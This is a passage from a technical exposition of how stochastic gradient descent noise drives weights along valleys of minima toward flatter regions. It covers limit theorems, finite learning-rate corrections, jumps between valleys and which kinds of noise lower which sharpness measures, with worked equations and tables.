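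No random term remains in the limit, so all runs that start from the same weights follow the same path. The paper's introduction has a factor of ½ because it takes the variance of the settled fluctuations to be η, whereas the balance equation gives η/2.

On the hyperbola uv = 1 we can solve the equation exactly. The imbalance decays as

u² − v² = (u₀² − v₀²) e^(−ct)

where u₀ and v₀ are the values at the start. The flow approaches the flattest fit on its branch. With c = 0.01, the imbalance halves in about 69 units of time, whatever the learning rate. At η = 0.001 that is 69 million steps.

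The same flow applies to some classifiers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, studied cross-entropy training in which each sampled label has a fixed probability of being switched to a random other class. For batches of B examples, they obtained the same equation with c = 1/B.

### How it differs from the local analyses

The earlier theorem by Blanc and colleagues covers about η^−1.6 steps. The drift is of order η² per step, so the weights move a distance of about η^0.4 over those steps. The table leaves out constant factors.

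| Learning rate η | Steps in the local analysis, η^−1.6 | Displacement, η^0.4 | Steps in the limit theorem, 1/η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 63,000 | 0.06 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 million | 0.025 | 100 million |

The local displacement shrinks to zero as η falls, whereas the displacement over 1/η² steps does not depend on η. Damian and colleagues add that the local argument holds only if the displacement is small compared with quantities that involve the dimension, which makes it too small to affect the model's predictions.

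Damian and colleagues extended the local method to more steps by repeating it. Their decomposition of SGD's path into a smooth path, a fluctuation and a small remainder holds for up to about 1/(η√λ) steps from a reference point near the valley. Here λ = ησ²/B. The smooth path descends the regularised loss L + λR, where R is close to ¼ tr H for small η. Once the smooth path has moved at least eight times the possible error, they choose a new reference point and start again.

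By the convergence theorem, label-noise SGD that starts near a point of almost zero loss comes, at some step, within a distance γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has length at most ε. The division by λ is needed because, for small λ, the gradient of L + λR is tiny at every exact fit, so all of them would otherwise qualify. The distance γ is necessary because the weights never stop fluctuating across the valley.

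The upper bound on how long this takes depends on an exponent δ, between 0 and ½, in an assumption that the loss cannot be too flat near its minima. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound is λ^(−1−δ)/η steps. For fixed σ and B, and with δ = ½, it grows as η^−2.5. This is longer than the natural time of 1/η², but SGD may arrive much sooner than the bound.

Damian and colleagues' theorem holds at finite learning rates, including some fairly close to the stability limit, but it describes only a point that SGD visits at some time. Li and colleagues' theorem describes SGD's whole path and allows any noise covariance, including noise along the valley, but it holds only in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero.

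### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives. This excludes networks with ReLU activations, but Gu and colleagues point out that smooth activations such as GeLU and softplus satisfy the assumption. Li and colleagues also assume that Γ is a smooth surface of local minima, and that the rank of H everywhere on Γ equals the number of directions normal to Γ. SGD must start in an open region U around Γ, and gradient flow from every point of U must lead to Γ.

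The constant-rank assumption fails where pieces of the valley cross, as the two axes do in the model f = u·v with target 0. In this model, H has rank 1 everywhere on the axes except at the origin, where it is zero. The trace u² + v² is smallest at the origin, so label noise pushes the weights toward the point where the assumption fails. On the u-axis the limiting flow is du/dt = −cu/2, which approaches the origin but doesn't reach it in finite time. The theorem therefore covers the flow over any finite time, but not its limit. Li and colleagues met the same difficulty in their application to sparse regression. All stationary points of the flow lie on the boundary of the valley, where the flow is undefined, so they needed a separate argument to prove that it converges to the right one.

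Damian and colleagues do not need constant rank. Their assumption about flatness near the minima holds, for some δ, for any loss that is analytic on a closed and bounded region, so it allows valleys that cross.

The limiting motion must also exist for all time and never leave U, because noise along the valley could otherwise carry the weights out of U or off to infinity. Li and colleagues relax this requirement. If Y stays within some closed and bounded part of Γ until time T with high probability, SGD stopped at the edge of that part still converges. According to *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023), the limiting motion exists for all time whenever the whole of Γ is closed and bounded. The hyperbola uv = 1 is unbounded, but the condition still holds under label noise because the path stays between its starting point and the flattest fit.

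The theorem also assumes that the noise at each step is a fresh, independent draw, whereas practical training usually shuffles the data and goes through all of it before repeating an example. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) analyses the shuffled version. Shuffled SGD behaves like SGD with independent draws in directions of high curvature, but in flat directions it also tends to reduce the trace of the gradient covariance.

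The noise must also average to zero at each point, so that it leaves the mean gradient unchanged. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) dropped this restriction in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, letting a random vector with variance σ² enter the loss in a much more general way. If the noise shifts the average gradient, as dropout does by switching off random parts of the network during training, the weights drift at a rate of order ησ² per step, even without fluctuations across the valley. The motion along Γ then takes about 1/(ησ²) steps and becomes deterministic in the limit. If the average gradient does not shift, as with label noise, the motion takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps, and Shalova and colleagues recover a limit of the kind that Li and colleagues found. In the 2024 paper's two-parameter simulations, with η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, these formulas give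 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

### Error at a fixed learning rate

The theorem gives no estimate of how close SGD is to the limiting motion at any particular η, because the proof establishes convergence but not its speed. Li and colleagues show that any sequence of learning rates going to zero has a subsequence along which the SGD paths converge, and that the limit is always Y. The theorem also fixes the time T before η goes to zero, so it doesn't cover runs much longer than 1/η² steps.

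Gu and colleagues proved the first error bound. They studied Local SGD, in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. Ordinary SGD is the case with one machine, so their result covers it too. They group the steps into long blocks, calculate the mean and covariance of the change in Φ over each block, and compare these with the limiting equation. For any smooth function g, the average of g(Φ(w)) over SGD runs, where w is the weights, differs from the average of g over the limiting motion by at most a constant times η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds throughout the T/η² steps. Once the weights reach the valley, they also stay within a distance of order √η of it with high probability, again up to logarithmic factors. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proves a bound with the same exponent for Adam and related methods.

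An error of order η^0.25 shrinks slowly as η decreases. At η = 0.001, η^0.25 is still 0.18. Halving it requires reducing η by a factor of 16, and the run then takes 256 times as many steps. The true error can be far smaller. On the hyperbola, for example, Hofmann's rate near the flattest point differs from the limiting rate by only 1 per cent at η = 0.01. The exponent 0.25 probably reflects the proof more than the behaviour of SGD, at least in simple models.

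Gu and colleagues also need stronger assumptions than Li and colleagues: derivatives of every order, bounded gradients, and a closed and bounded valley. They make the last assumption to keep the analysis manageable. The hyperbola uv = 1 extends to infinity, so their bound does not formally cover the simplest example of the drift.

### Dependence on the size of the model

None of these results shows how small η must be for a network of a given size. In the limit theorem, the model stays fixed while η goes to zero. Gu and colleagues' constant does not depend on η but can depend on the function g. They do not work out how the constant grows with the number of parameters.

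A larger data set may require a smaller learning rate. Under label noise, once the fluctuations have settled in all n normal directions, they have variance ηc/2 in each, so the mean squared distance from the valley is nηc/2. With η = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the typical distance is about 0.22 for 10,000 training examples and 2.2 for a million. The argument works only if this distance is small compared with the distance over which the Hessian changes.

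Damian and colleagues' theorem doesn't spell out its polynomial dependence on the numbers of examples and parameters, but their proof contains an explicit bound on the size of the fluctuations. For n examples and d parameters, this bound is at least √(2λnd). Keeping it below 0.1 with 10,000 examples and a million parameters would require λ to be less than 10⁻¹². The fluctuations are much smaller than the bound, so this limit on λ shows how far the proof is from covering real networks but doesn't predict when the drift would fail.

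*Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) uses partial differential equations to study a different problem, how long SGD takes to leave a ball of radius R around a minimum, and makes the dependence on the number of parameters d explicit. It uses the continuous approximation to SGD and assumes that the loss is convex in the ball and that the gradient noise from a single example has variance at most s in every direction. A run that starts within a distance r of the minimum then takes on average at least B(R² − r²)/(η²sd) steps to leave the ball. This bound has the familiar factor 1/η² and is inversely proportional to d. It does not carry over to a curved valley, because the loss there is generally not convex. For example, just outside the hyperbola near (1, 1), where uv is slightly greater than 1, the loss curves downward in the direction (1, −1).

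## How does the learning rate change the speed and direction of the drift?

Li, Wang and Arora's theorem describes the limit in which η goes to zero, but real training runs use a fixed η. The size of η sets the speed of the drift. It also affects which measure of sharpness the drift lowers and whether the weights can move from one valley to another.

### Speed at small learning rates

Each step moves the weights along the valley by η²c/4 times the slope of the trace. Halving η therefore quadruples the number of steps needed to drift along the same path, but only doubles the number needed for ordinary descent toward the valley. With half the learning rate and twice as many steps, SGD descends equally far but drifts only half as far along the valley.

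The four-parameter loss that Wei and Schwab used to test the η² dependence was

L = |θ₃ + θ₄| θ₁² + |θ₃ + 2θ₄| θ₂²

Changing θ₁ or θ₂ moves the point out of the valley, and changing θ₃ or θ₄ moves it along the valley. While both expressions inside the bars are positive, the trace is 4θ₃ + 6θ₄, so its slope along the valley is (4, 6) everywhere. The squared length of that slope is 52, so by the drift formula the trace should fall by 13η²c per step. Over the 1,000 steps that Wei and Schwab measured, the predicted fall is 1.3c at η = 0.01 and 0.013c at η = 0.001. Wei and Schwab chose the loss and the noise to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the agreement they found confirms the exponent of η in the formula but is weak evidence about networks.

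Batch size B affects the drift through the noise strength c = σ²/B. In the regularised loss L + λR of Damian and colleagues, the weight λ = ησ²/B is the learning rate times this noise strength, and the drift per step is ηλ times the slope of R.

| Change | λ | Drift per step | Drift per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve η | halves | falls to a quarter | falls to a quarter |
| Double B | halves | halves | falls to a quarter |
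| Double both | same | doubles | same |

The last row agrees with the linear scaling rule, which raises η in proportion to B. Doubling both halves the number of steps in each pass, and the larger drift per step makes up for it exactly. This holds only while η times the curvature is small.

For minibatch noise, Wei and Schwab use a slightly different factor, (1/B)(1 − B/n), for a data set of n examples. When the batch is the whole data set, this factor is zero and there is no drift. Label noise remains in that case, with c = σ²/n, because new label errors are drawn at every step.

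### Finite steps make the fluctuations wider

In the loss ½h(y)x², the balance between kicks and restoring slope gave x a variance of

V = ηc/(2 − ηh)

The earlier argument approximated the variance of x as ηc/2. The exact variance is ηc/(2 − ηh), which is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh). The slope along the valley is ½h′x², so the drift is faster by the same factor.

| ηh | Share of x left after one step, 1 − ηh | Speed-up of the drift, 2/(2 − ηh) |
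|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 10 |

At ηh = 1, the restoring slope cancels the whole displacement at every step, so x is just the latest kick. At ηh = 1.8, each step overshoots and the weights land on the other side of the valley at 80 per cent of their previous distance, so the effect of a kick alternates in sign and lasts for many steps. At ηh = 2, the displacement never shrinks, so there is no steady state.

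### From the trace toward the largest eigenvalue

A speed-up that depends on curvature also changes the direction of the drift once there are several normal directions, because the steep ones gain more than the gentle ones. With the exact variance, the average change in y per step is

−η²c·h′/(2(2 − ηh))

This is −ηλ times the slope of the function −(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2), as one can check by differentiating. Damian and colleagues obtain the regulariser for a general model by adding up this function over the eigenvalues of H:

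R = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/2)

The logarithm of a matrix here means the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the logarithm of each eigenvalue. Writing h₁, h₂ and so on for the eigenvalues of H, with h₁ the largest, the series expansion is

R = Σᵢ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + η²hᵢ³/48 + …)

The first term of R is a quarter of the trace, which is the regulariser in the small-η theory. The later terms penalise large eigenvalues more than small ones. R increases by ¼ per unit of hᵢ when ηhᵢ is close to zero, and by 2.5 per unit when ηhᵢ is 1.8.

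The three invented spectra that earlier showed the trace, the log-determinant and the largest eigenvalue disagreeing also show the change in R.

| Non-zero eigenvalues | R as η → 0 | R at η = 0.2 | R at η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 2.84 |
| 5.5 and 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.02 | unstable |
| 3 and 3 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 2.50 |

In the first column, R increases with the trace. At η = 0.2, the spectrum with eigenvalues 5.5 and 0.1 has the highest R of the three. For η above 0.4, SGD cannot settle where an eigenvalue is 5.5, and the spectrum with eigenvalues 3 and 3 has the lowest R despite having the highest trace. The spectra are then ordered by their largest eigenvalue.

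When η = (2 − ν)/h₁ for a small positive ν, the term for h₁ in R is about (h₁/4) log(2/ν). This term grows without bound as ν shrinks, while the terms for smaller eigenvalues stay finite, so R divided by log(2/ν) approaches h₁/4. (Damian and colleagues leave out the ¼.) The logarithm grows slowly, so the other eigenvalues keep some influence until η is very close to 2/h₁. The theorem does not cover this limit, because it requires ηh₁ to stay below 2 by a fixed margin, and its constants get worse as that margin shrinks.

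The change of direction can produce motion where the small-η formula gives none. The earlier valley with a constant trace is an example:

L = ½(2 + y)x₁² + ½(2 − y)x₂²

With the exact variances, x₁² is slightly larger on average than x₂² when y is positive, because its direction is steeper. The average change in y per step is then

−η³cy/(4(1 − η)² − η²y²)

which leads toward y = 0, where the largest eigenvalue is lowest. With c = 0.01 and y small, y halves in about 550 steps at η = 0.5, in 225,000 at η = 0.1 and in 270 million at η = 0.01. A limit theorem on the time scale of 1/η² steps cannot register this motion, which takes of the order of 1/η³.

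Lowering η and raising B both reduce λ, but they therefore affect the drift differently. The analysis by Damian and colleagues requires only that λ be small, which a larger batch achieves even when η stays large. The larger batch shrinks the fluctuations, but high-curvature directions keep their extra weight in the drift. Doubling both η and B leaves λ unchanged but doubles ηh. In a direction where ηh goes from 0.9 to 1.8, the speed-up factor rises from 1.8 to 10, and the linear scaling rule fails.

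### Exact finite-step results from 2026

For the model f = u·v, Hofmann found a drift rate of a²σ²/(1 − a) per step, where a is the learning rate. This matches the formula above, although Hofmann derived it in a different way. The curvature h at the point (1, 1) is 2, so the speed-up factor 2/(2 − ah) equals 1/(1 − a).

The formula diverges at a = 1, where (1, 1) loses stability, but the true rate stays finite. Once a is within about σ of 1, the curved shape of the loss limits the fluctuations, and Hofmann's approximation gives a rate of 0.676σ at a = 1. This approximation replaces the discrete motion with a continuous one, a step Hofmann does not prove valid. For σ = 0.01, the imbalance halves in about 14,000 steps at a = 0.5, 860 steps at a = 0.9 and 100 steps at a = 1. Close to a = 1, the simulated rate was within 1 per cent of the prediction for σ = 0.01 and 35 per cent above it for σ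 = 0.08.

A large learning rate can also move the weights along the valley without any noise. If the weights start next to a point of the valley where the curvature exceeds 2/a, where a is the learning rate, the error grows and changes sign at every step, and this shrinks the imbalance. The curvature falls until the weights reach a stable part of the valley, where the oscillation dies out and the movement along the valley stops. In one of Hofmann's examples, a is 0.6, so the stability limit is 3.33. Descent started at an imbalance of 3.2, where the trace is 3.77, and ended at an imbalance of about 2.15 and a trace of 2.94, well below the limit.

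Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, treat general models. They follow the mean m and the covariance C of the weights over many runs from the same start, and derive a pair of coupled equations for them. The mean descends the effective loss

L + ½ tr(CH)

with C held fixed when one takes the gradient. In a direction of curvature h where the gradient noise has variance s, and if the curvature is the same in every batch, the variance C follows

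dC/dt = −2hC + ηh²C + ηs

Here each step advances time by η. The term −2hC comes from the pull of the valley walls, and ηs comes from the noise. The middle term comes from the finite step size and is missing from the usual continuous approximation to SGD. Setting s = ch and dC/dt = 0 gives C = ηc/(2 − ηh), the same variance as before. Without the middle term, C would be ηc/2 for every h, and the approximation would be stable at any learning rate.

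Real minibatches differ in curvature as well as in slope. If κ is the variance of the curvature across examples, divided by the square of its mean, then ηh²C becomes ηh²(1 + κ/B)C, so sampling acts like a larger learning rate. With κ = 1, B = 32 and ηh = 1.8, the drift speeds up by a factor of 14 instead of 10, and the variance diverges at a curvature of 1.94/η instead of 2/η. A further correction, from the coupling of gradient noise to the third derivative, changed this threshold by less than 1 per cent in Schmid and Murray's test. The threshold applies to the average squared displacement, which is dominated by a few runs with very large excursions, so typical runs can stay bounded somewhat beyond it.

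Schmid and Murray tested the equations on a linear network with 8 weights, using 800 runs per setting, and on a small two-layer classifier that separates the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They trained 256 copies of the classifier for 200 steps from the same partly trained state. The equations predicted the mean weights to within sampling error and, at low and moderate noise, the total variance to within 10 per cent. Setting C to zero made the predicted mean less accurate, especially with smaller batches. At the smallest batch sizes the equations failed because the distribution of the runs developed heavy tails, which a mean and a covariance cannot describe. The tests used at most a few thousand weights and followed the drift for far fewer than 1/η² steps.

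The finite-step regime matters in ordinary training. As Schmid and Murray note, networks trained by gradient descent typically reach the edge of stability, where η times the largest eigenvalue is close to 2, and SGD settles somewhat below that value. The factor 2/(2 − ηh) may then be large for the steepest few directions. Most eigenvalues in a trained network are far smaller, and the small-η formula remains accurate for them.

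### Jumps between valleys

Everything so far concerns motion inside one connected valley. Gradient noise can also carry the weights over a barrier into another one, and here the learning rate has a much stronger effect. Let ΔL be the height of the barrier and let the noise have variance ch across a valley of curvature h. Kramers' formula, a classical estimate for a particle shaken over a barrier, gives an average escape time that grows as

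exp(2ΔL/(ηch))

as long as the exponent is well above 1. The table evaluates this factor for ΔL = 0.1 and c = 1, leaving out a prefactor that varies far more slowly.

| Learning rate η | Escape factor, curvature 2 | Escape factor, curvature 4 | Drift time scale, 1/η² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 150 | 12 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 490 million | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 million |

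As the learning rate η falls, the drift slows but can still happen over a long run, whereas jumps between valleys practically stop. The sharper valley is easier to leave because the noise is stronger there.

At larger learning rates, jumps between valleys may well decide where the weights end up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and saved the weights at many points along the way. From each saved state they continued with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and goes down into the valley below. Continuations from later states ended in flatter solutions with lower test loss. From what they call the freezing time on, all continuations misclassified nearly the same test images, which they took as a sign that the weights had settled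 in one valley. In most settings, the weights had settled by the time the network first reached 100% training accuracy.

They repeated the experiment for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. The freezing time, measured as η times the number of steps, increased with η/B, and settings with later freezing gave flatter final solutions. They measured flatness as the inverse geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues, which is closer to the log-determinant than to the trace. Test accuracy hardly varied between settings.

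A two-valley model in the same paper explains why stronger noise helps the weights end up in the flatter valley. With the numbers from the table, and two valleys of curvature 2 and 4 separated by an equally high barrier, Yang and colleagues' formula puts the weights in the flatter valley 99.5 per cent of the time at η = 0.01 and 94.5 per cent at η = 0.02. More noise therefore weakens the preference if the odds have time to settle. But in training the barriers grow as the loss falls, and the weights eventually stop jumping between valleys. Stronger noise keeps them jumping until the barriers are higher and the preference is stronger. In their simulations this second effect outweighed the first, and the share of runs that ended in the flatter valley rose with both η and the noise strength.

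How far this describes real networks depends on whether the endpoints lie in separate valleys. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the paths they interpolated between endpoints, but two solutions can have a barrier on the straight line between them and still be connected by a curved path of zero loss. Wei and Schwab traced such a path, a chain of low-loss solutions. Their result held only after the first few passes through the data, so the two findings are consistent if SGD mostly jumps between valleys early in training and then drifts within one.

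### Do small learning rates reach equally good solutions?

Around 2019, training usually began with a large learning rate that was lowered later, and a small rate from the start gave worse test accuracy. This seems to conflict with the theory of the drift, which implies that a small rate only makes the drift slower, at least if the flattest reachable point is also the best one.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proposed that the learning rate affects generalisation by changing the order in which a network learns different patterns, an explanation that doesn't involve valleys or sharpness. They proved that, on a learning problem they constructed, a two-layer network generalises better when it starts with a large rate that later falls than when it trains at a small rate throughout. They also added a small, easily memorised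 patch to CIFAR-10 images. The network trained at a small rate relied too much on the patch early on, which reduced its accuracy on unmodified images. The advantage of a large initial rate arises before the training loss reaches zero, so it is not evidence for a drift along the valley.

A year later, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, disputed that good generalisation needs a large initial learning rate. They studied networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network so that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The length of the weight vector therefore doesn't affect the function the network computes, but it does affect how much a step of a given size changes that function. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, keeps that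 length from growing. They found that the speed of learning settles at a level determined by the product of the learning rate and the weight decay factor, which they called the intrinsic learning rate. From experiments and a heuristic argument, they conjectured that the network reaches an equilibrium in function space after a number of steps proportional to the inverse of this product, whereas the standard continuous analysis gives an exponential bound.

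With a weight decay factor of 0.0005, for example, the inverse of its product with the learning rate is 20,000 steps at η = 0.1 and 200,000 at η = 0.01. A tenfold smaller rate needs ten times as many steps, whereas the drift would need a hundred times as many. The conjecture therefore supports the view that small rates catch up given enough steps, but its scaling suggests a different process from the one in the limit theorem, which does not involve weight decay.

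Reviewers at NeurIPS, which published the paper, questioned what the experiments had refuted. One objected that a small learning rate can still give a large effective rate if the weight decay is changed. The area chair agreed in the summary, calling it "somewhat a strawman argument" to attribute to others the claim that small rates never generalise (NeurIPS, 2020). The usual claim compares a large and a small rate with all other settings fixed. The objection is consistent with the paper's own result that the product of learning rate and weight decay sets the equilibrium, so lowering one while raising the other changes little.

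Later work suggests that both groups described real effects. Yang and colleagues also found that the early, noisy phase affects which solution the network reaches, as Li, Wei and Ma had argued, but they attribute this to jumps between valleys and found only small differences in accuracy. Li, Lyu and Arora conjecture that weight decay and normalisation can remove the influence of a network's starting point. Where that happens, a long run at a small learning rate may make up for a poor early phase. Drift alone might not be enough, because it cannot move the weights out of the valley they entered.

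### Training budgets and rate decay

If the learning rate changes during a run, the distance that the weights drift depends on the sum of η² over all steps, as long as ηh stays small. A common kind of schedule on 50,000 examples with batches of 128 uses 100 passes at η = 0.1, then 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001. The sum of η² is about 391 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 0.02 in the third, so more than 99 per cent of the drift along the valley happens before the first reduction.

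Some learning rate schedules allow almost no drift, however long the run. A textbook condition for SGD to converge requires the sum of the learning rates to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. A rate of 0.5/k at step k satisfies it, and its squares add up to 0.41. On the hyperbola uv = 1 with c = 0.01, the imbalance halves each time the sum of squares grows by about 69, so under this schedule it would change by less than half a per cent. If the rate falls as 1/√k instead, the sum of squares keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

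Lowering the learning rate still helps because it reduces the fluctuations across the valley. In the steady state, these fluctuations raise the average training loss by about (ηc/4) tr H. With c = 0.01 and a trace of 100, the excess is 0.025 at η = 0.1 and 0.00025 at η = 0.001. This is consistent with what Li, Lyu and Arora wrote in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, that a few final passes at a very small rate are necessary to reach the best accuracy and that this last stage does not reach equilibrium. Raising the batch size by some factor lowers the excess loss, and slows the drift per pass through the data, as much as cutting the rate by the same factor.

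The same amount of drift takes a hundred times as many steps at η = 0.01 as at η = 0.1, so a high learning rate for most of the run, with a short decay at the end, works better when the drift is wanted. This assumes that c stays constant, which is true under label noise but not under minibatch noise with squared loss.

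## Which kinds of noise lead to flatter regions, and which do not?

At small learning rates, the drift depends on how strong the noise is in each normal direction relative to the curvature there. The two-parameter loss L = ½h(y)x² shows why. Suppose the noise across the valley has variance s, which may be any positive function of y. The balance between kicks and restoring slope then gives x² an average of ηs/(2h), so the average change in y per step is

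−(η²/4) · (s/h) · h′

With label noise, the ratio s/h is a constant c. Any other positive s changes the speed of the drift but not its direction. So when there is only one normal direction, noise across the valley always pushes the weights toward lower curvature.

With several normal directions, each curvature hᵢ has its own ratio. If the noise is uncorrelated between the principal directions of H, the average step is

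−(η²/4) Σᵢ (sᵢ/hᵢ) ∇hᵢ, taken along the valley

The weights can now move to a sharper place, because flattening a noisy direction may steepen a quiet one. Take the loss

L = ½(2 + y)x₁² + ½(4 − 2y)x₂²

for y between −2 and 2, where the trace is 6 − y. If both ratios equal 1, y rises by η²/4 per step and the trace falls. If only x₁ receives noise, y falls instead, because that lowers 2 + y, and the trace rises.

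### Isotropic noise and the log-determinant

With isotropic noise of variance c, the ratio is c/h and y drifts by −(η²c/4)·h′/h per step. Since h′/h is the slope of ln h, isotropic noise moves y down the slope of ln h, while label noise moves it down the slope of h. In the example h = 1 + y² with c = 1, y = 2 and η = 0.01, the drift is 0.00002 per step, a fifth of the drift under label noise.

Isotropic noise also makes y wander at random. Over 10,000 steps, this spreads y by about 1, while the drift moves it by only about 0.2, so a single run of that length does not reveal the drift.

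Li and colleagues give the general result as Corollary 5.1. For Σ equal to the identity matrix, the limiting diffusion is Brownian motion on Γ plus a drift of

−¼ ∇ ln det₊ H, taken along the valley

where ln det₊ H is the log-determinant. The July 2022 version of the paper prints ½ here, but the paper's own main theorem gives ¼. The normal part of the noise is the projection P onto the normal directions, and the equation HS + SH = P has the solution S = ½H†. The normal regularisation term, −½∇³L[S], then equals −¼∇³L[H†], and ∇³L[H†] is the gradient of the log-determinant. The printed proof leaves out the ½ that comes from solving for S.

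A separate argument confirms the coefficient of ¼. Gradient descent with weak isotropic noise of variance 1 has an equilibrium probability density proportional to exp(−2L/η). At each point of the valley, the weights spread across normal direction i over a width proportional to 1/√hᵢ, so the total probability near that point is proportional to 1/√(det₊ H). A random walk with unit variance and a drift of −a∇ ln det₊ H settles into a density proportional to (det₊ H)^(−2a), so a must be ¼.

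The coefficient can determine whether the weights reach a steady state. For h = 1 + y², a coefficient of ½ would give a density proportional to 1/(1 + y²), which has a finite integral, so y would stay mostly near the flattest point. The correct coefficient gives 1/√(1 + y²), whose integral is infinite, so there is no steady state. Instead, y keeps returning to the flattest point between longer and longer excursions.

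On the hyperbola uv = 1, isotropic noise does not lower the average trace. Each step's noise adds η²c on average to both u² and v², so the average imbalance u² − v² stays the same to order η², whereas label noise shrinks it. The trace is √((u² − v²)² + 4), so its average rises as the imbalances of different runs spread apart. Starting from (2, ½), the average trace at first rises at a rate of about 0.44c per 1/η² steps. The average of its logarithm falls at the same time, so a typical run gets slightly flatter while a few get much sharper.

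### Choosing noise to lower a given quantity

Wei and Schwab turned the calculation around and asked which noise would lower a chosen function f of the positive eigenvalues λᵢ. Their Theorem 2 covers any f that does not decrease when an eigenvalue grows. They add noise to full gradient descent, independently along each normal direction, with variance

Cᵢᵢ = λᵢ ∂f/∂λᵢ

The ratio of noise to curvature is then ∂f/∂λᵢ, so the sum in the drift formula becomes the gradient of f. On average, f falls by (η²/4)‖∇f‖² per step, where ∇f is the gradient along the valley.

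| Quantity f to lower | Noise variance along a direction of curvature λᵢ |
|---|---|
| Trace, Σ λᵢ | λᵢ |
| Log-determinant, Σ ln λᵢ | the same in every normal direction |
| Half the sum of squares, ½ Σ λᵢ² | λᵢ² |
| Largest eigenvalue | λᵢ in the steepest direction, zero elsewhere |

If the noise variance grows as λᵢ^p, SGD reduces Σ λᵢ^p/p. When p is above 1, as in the cross-entropy layers that Zhang, Yang and Tu measured, this sum penalises steep directions more than the trace does.

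Unlike ordinary isotropic noise, the noise in the second row has no component along the valley, so it causes no random walk. Wei and Schwab suggested basing new training algorithms on it, since the determinant appears in Bayesian estimates of how well a model will generalise. Producing this noise requires finding the normal directions at every step, and a network with one output has as many of them as it has training examples.

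They tested the distinction on a loss with four parameters:

L = (4 − 2e^(−θ₃²−θ₄²)) θ₁² + e^(−(θ₃−θ₄)²) θ₂²

The valley is the plane θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. Along the line θ₄ = −θ₃ in that plane, the trace and the determinant change in opposite directions.

| Position (θ₃, θ₄) | Trace | Product of the two positive eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| (1, −1) | 7.5 | 0.27 |

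From (0.5, −0.5), noise proportional to H pushes the weights toward the origin, and equal noise in the two normal directions pushes them away from it. Wei and Schwab trained the model with each kind of noise from the same starting point. The trace fell with noise proportional to H, and the determinant fell with equal noise, as the theorem predicts.

### Noise that makes SGD circle the valley

Theorem 2 gives noise that lowers a chosen quantity. If we start from the noise instead, such a quantity may not exist, because a given noise lowers a fixed function of the eigenvalues only if the ratios sᵢ/hᵢ are the partial derivatives of one function. Damian and colleagues met this problem when they extended their analysis from label noise to general noise. Near any point of the valley, SGD lowers a sum of the entries of H, weighted by the covariance of the fluctuations at that point. The covariance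 changes as SGD moves, so the quantity being lowered changes too. Their proof of convergence fails for general noise because no single quantity decreases from one reference point to the next.

They also constructed a model in which minibatch SGD never settles. It has six parameters, x, y, z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄, and thirteen training examples, all with target 0. One output is x² + y² − 1, which holds x and y on a circle of radius 1. Eight outputs form four pairs:

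(1 − y)z₁ ± 1, (1 + y)z₂ ± 1, (1 − x)z₃ ± 1, (1 + x)z₄ ± 1

(The paper's list has z₄ in place of z₃ in the sixth function, which must be a misprint.) The two members of a pair are fit by opposite values of z, so their combined loss is lowest at z = 0, where each has an error of 1. The lowest loss is therefore above zero, and minibatch noise persists there because each step samples different examples. The last four outputs, (1 − x)z₁, (1 + x)z₂, (1 + y)z₃ and (1 − y)z₄, are zero on the circle, so they add curvature but no noise.

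With batches of one example, the ratios of noise to curvature at the point (x, y) = (1, 0) are 1 for z₁, 8/9 for z₄, 1/3 for z₂ and 0 for z₃. As y increases, the curvatures along z₁ and z₄ fall and the curvature along z₂ rises. The curvature along z₂ has less weight because its ratio is smaller, so SGD drifts toward larger y. A quarter of the way round the circle, the four z parameters have exchanged roles, and the drift continues in the same way. The drift formula gives anticlockwise motion around the whole circle, with one lap taking about 80/η² steps, or 800,000 at η = 0.01. Damian and colleagues ran SGD from (1, 0) and found that x followed a cosine curve and y a sine curve.

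SGD is not minimising any fixed function of position here, because such a function would have to fall throughout the lap and yet return to its starting value at the end. The trace of H is 22/13 at every point of the circle, so noise proportional to H would cause no drift.

Li and colleagues proved that such motion can continue forever, using a simpler loss and noise that they specified directly. Their valley is also a circle, with at least three extra parameters perpendicular to it. The curvature along each extra parameter rises and falls once per lap, and the peaks are evenly spaced round the circle. If the ratio of noise to curvature were constant, the pushes over a full lap would cancel, because every curvature returns to its starting value. Li and colleagues instead made each ratio largest where the corresponding curvature falls fastest in the anticlockwise direction. The limiting motion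 then circles at a constant speed, and they compare it to a three-phase electric motor. Both models were designed to circle, so they disprove the general claim that SGD always minimises something but provide little evidence of how often real networks circle.

### Label noise that differs between outputs

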